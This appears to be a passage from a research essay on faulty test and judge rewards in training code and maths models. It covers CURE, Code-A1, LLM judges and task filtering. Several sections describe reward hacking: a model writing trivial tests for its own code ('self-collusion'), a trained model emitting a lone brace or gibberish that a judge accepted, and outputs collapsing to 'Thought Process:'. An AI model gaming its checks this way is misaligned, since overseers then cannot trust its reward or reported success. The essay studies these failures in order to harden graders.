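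Almost twice as many problems then had tests that were right at least 90% of the time on both correct and wrong submissions. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the original data and on their best problems. The new tests raised its success rate from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. These gains are modest, given that about 40% of the problems in the replaced set were practically unsolvable. The training algorithm, DAPO, discards groups of rollouts with uniform rewards, so those problems probably wasted computing time more than they misled the model.

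Later projects kept finding errors. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that revising its tests over several rounds of feedback cut the share of correct solutions rejected from 14.0% to 10.6%, and the share of wrong ones accepted from 10.6% to 9.1%. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes refining both validators and checkers because the original checkers gave false verdicts. *AetherCode* (2025) reports no errors of either kind after experts revised the generated tests, but only on the solutions its developers had collected. All these error rates come from programs that people or models had already written, so they are weak evidence of how often the tests would reject a method nobody has tried.

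Checkers for agents seem harder to write. *VerifierBench* (2026) measures whether models can write them, using cases with known verdicts. In one setting, 70 of 222 model-written checkers rejected every case, and those 70 made 529 of the 554 wrongful rejections. A single known good output would expose a checker that rejects everything. The few wrongful rejections by the other 152 checkers would be harder to notice and could do more harm in training.

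### Training the solver and the test-writer together

Tests written before training can't be adjusted to what the model learns. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write both solutions and tests, a method they call CURE. For each problem, the model writes several solutions and several tests, and they run every solution on those tests and on some trusted tests that come with the problem. A solution earns one point for each trusted test it passes, and counts as correct if it passes them all. A generated test that accepts every correct solution earns one point for each wrong solution it rejects. A test that rejects any correct solution loses one point for each wrong solution it accepts.

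Suppose ten of 16 solutions are correct. A test that accepts those ten and rejects four of the six wrong ones scores +4. A test that rejects one correct solution and accepts two wrong ones scores −2. A test that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0, so the model gains nothing from writing either.

After this training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters wrote correct code 5.3% more often. The gain was 9.0% when they wrote several solutions and submitted the one that passed the most of their own tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues also used the trained model's tests to reward a different training run, and report gains competitive with those from trusted tests.

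CURE needs no human solutions, but its trusted tests still define which solutions are correct. If those tests reject a valid solution, the solver loses reward and the test-writer gets more reward for rejecting it too. The mistake in the trusted tests then carries over to the tests the model writes.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that a single model has an incentive to write weak tests for its own code. If it can read the code it is testing, it can write trivial tests and gain more reward from the solutions that pass than it loses for the weak tests. Hiding the code prevents this "self-collusion", but then the tests can't target particular bugs. Code-A1 therefore uses two models with opposed rewards, one rewarded for writing code that passes the tests and the other for writing tests that the code fails.

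The test-writer reads a solution and proposes five tests. The computer runs a reference solution on each input, drops the inputs that cause errors, and replaces any wrong expected output with the reference solution's output. Half of the test-writer's reward depends on how many of its tests were valid, which discourages it from writing impossible ones. The system also saves and reuses the tests that the solver failed. Wang, Yan and colleagues report that solvers of three sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, matched or beat models trained on human-annotated tests.

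This resembles self-play in Go, since the tests get harder as the solver improves. But the winner in Go depends on the rules, whereas here it depends on the reference solution. Once the solver's function returns the same result as the reference on every input, no valid test can fail it, so the reward can't train the solver beyond matching the reference.

The opposed rewards could also make tests stricter than the task. The test-writer gains whenever the solver disagrees with the reference solution, even about things the task leaves open. If a task asks for the average of a list and doesn't mention empty lists, the reference might return 0 where the solver reports an error, so the test-writer has good reason to try an empty list. This is an inference from the reward. SWE-bench's overly strict tests have the same fault, but here a model would be rewarded for finding such cases.

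### Shared blind spots

Opposed rewards remove the incentive to collude, but they don't give the two models different knowledge. Code-A1's solver and test-writer start as copies of the same model. Suppose that model misreads "between 1 and n" as excluding n. The reference solution corrects any wrong expected output, but the test-writer may never test n, and then a wrong solution passes. Other tests keep the model's own expected outputs, such as those CURE's model uses to pick among its own solutions. With those tests, the same misreading can make a wrong solution pass and a correct one fail.

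The analysis behind CURE gives a condition for when this matters. Let p be the share of generated tests that are right, and assume that a correct solution passes every right test and fails every wrong one. A wrong solution passes a right test with probability a and a wrong test with probability b. The correct solution then passes a share p of the tests and the wrong one passes pa + (1 − p)b, so the correct solution's lead is

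$$\mu = p(1-a) - (1-p)\,b.$$

Adding tests makes it more certain that the correct solution scores higher if μ is positive, and that the wrong one does if μ is negative. If the two numbers that describe the tests alone are fixed at p = 0.6 and a = 0.5, μ is 0.26 when b is 0.1, because mistakes in the code and in the tests rarely coincide, and −0.06 when b is 0.9, because they usually do. Wang, Yang and colleagues say that wrong tests rarely favour wrong solutions in practice, but that this can fail to hold when the tests are inaccurate, the problem is ambiguous or the answer is yes or no.

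Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, come closest to measuring b. They had three models write 50 tests per problem, using 1,840 contest problems that averaged 37 wrong human submissions each. Many of the tests were invalid, and the valid ones often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong submissions. On problems with official tests, the models' own solutions did substantially better on the models' tests than on the official ones.

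Ma and colleagues interpret this as a model's blind spot for its own mistakes, but weak tests are easy for any program to pass, whoever wrote it. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether a model's tests miss its own mistakes more often than similarly difficult mistakes made by another model.

They also found that models' errors cluster tightly while human errors vary widely, and that tests built from model-generated data missed human bugs much more often than model bugs. This is partly reassuring for training, where the errors to catch are a model's. But tests can miss model errors too, as Ma and colleagues found with LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that uses models to help generate many of its tests. When they submitted model solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests to the contest site LeetCode, 20% failed on medium problems and 40% on hard ones.

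More tests of the same kind don't help much. If the results of n tests have an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to only about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent tests, which never exceeds 1/ρ. If each test catches a given bug 20% of the time and ρ is 0.3, any number of tests is equivalent to at most 3.3 independent ones, which together catch the bug about 52% of the time. Ma and colleagues got much further by showing the test-writing model both correct and incorrect human solutions, which raised the share of wrong submissions caught to 90.6%. However, the tests caught every known wrong submission on only 32.6% of the problems.

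### Models as judges

A language model can also recheck the verdicts of an ordinary checker. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based answer checkers on 8,000 responses to mathematics problems, using GPT-4o to judge which were correct. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of the right ones. They rejected right answers more often when the problems were hard and when stronger models had written the answers, as the ceiling argument predicts.

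Huang and colleagues then had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the combined checker averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone. More training didn't close the gap. This is some evidence against the view that false negatives only delay learning, although the comparison uses the best checkpoint from each run.

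They next trained the judge on labelled examples. On fixed data, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and more of the answers it accepted were correct. As a training reward it did worse. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers fell. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish, which the judge accepted. The model's best score was 55.6%, hardly above the score from training with the rules alone.

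The untrained judge also accepted many such answers when Huang and colleagues fed them to it, but the model in training never found them. They suspect it wasn't capable enough. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that a model can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can produce the outputs that trigger it. They cite a case in which a judge favoured certain opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". A judge that is safe with today's model may therefore fail with a stronger one, so a hybrid checker could raise the ceiling for a while and then stop working.

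Judges that write out their reasoning before deciding were the easiest to fool, while one that returned a verdict directly resisted nearly all the attacks. When Huang and colleagues trained against that judge, its verdicts stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout. Larger judges also work better, at least for code. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, training with a 30-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.871, much closer to the 0.900 reached with real tests than training with the small judge.

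### Which tasks survive filtering

Developers also repair a training set by removing tasks. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, questioned 18 people from companies that build training tasks and from the laboratories that use them. They most consistently asked for graders that a model can't cheat. One researcher said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved", which means graders should give few false positives. Another noted that some solutions that pass the same unit tests have better design trade-offs than others, which Barber and Denain describe as a challenge for grading.

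A blind solve, in which a second person attempts the task without help and the checker grades the result, can protect against wrongful rejection. One founder wanted this for any task that models never pass, because the task may be infeasible. A blind solve would probably have exposed the pylint test, since few people would name their helper function `get_annotation` by chance. But it tests the checker on only one more method, and a person chooses that method. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so paying for a second solution may be worthwhile.

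Several people wanted models to pass each task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Anthropic's engineers regard a 0% pass rate as a sign of a broken task, but they were writing about evaluations of frontier models. Filtering training tasks the same way could also remove sound ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are broken, and another 100 are sound but so hard that the model solves each about once in 200 attempts. Requiring one pass in 64 attempts would remove all 50 broken tasks and about 73 of the hard ones, from which a capable model has most to learn. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested keeping some tasks with a 0% pass rate in the mix, because they become learnable after some training.

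The filter is also likely to keep many of the tasks that do the most damage. A task whose checker rejects everything has no effect on training anyway. But if the checker accepts one working fix in 50, as in the earlier pylint example, the task has a 73% chance of producing at least one pass in 64 attempts. It then stays in the set and trains the model to use the name the contributor chose. The CodeContests+ filter avoids both problems by running submissions already known to be correct, but that works only for tasks that people have solved many times.

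Interviewees might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. This saves compute, but it could gradually raise the share of faulty tasks in the training set. If a checker rejects 40% of correct work at random, the pass rate can't rise above 60%, so the task stays in the set even after the model has mastered it. Developers could send tasks that never reach the threshold to the kind of agent-assisted review that OpenAI used on SWE-bench Pro.
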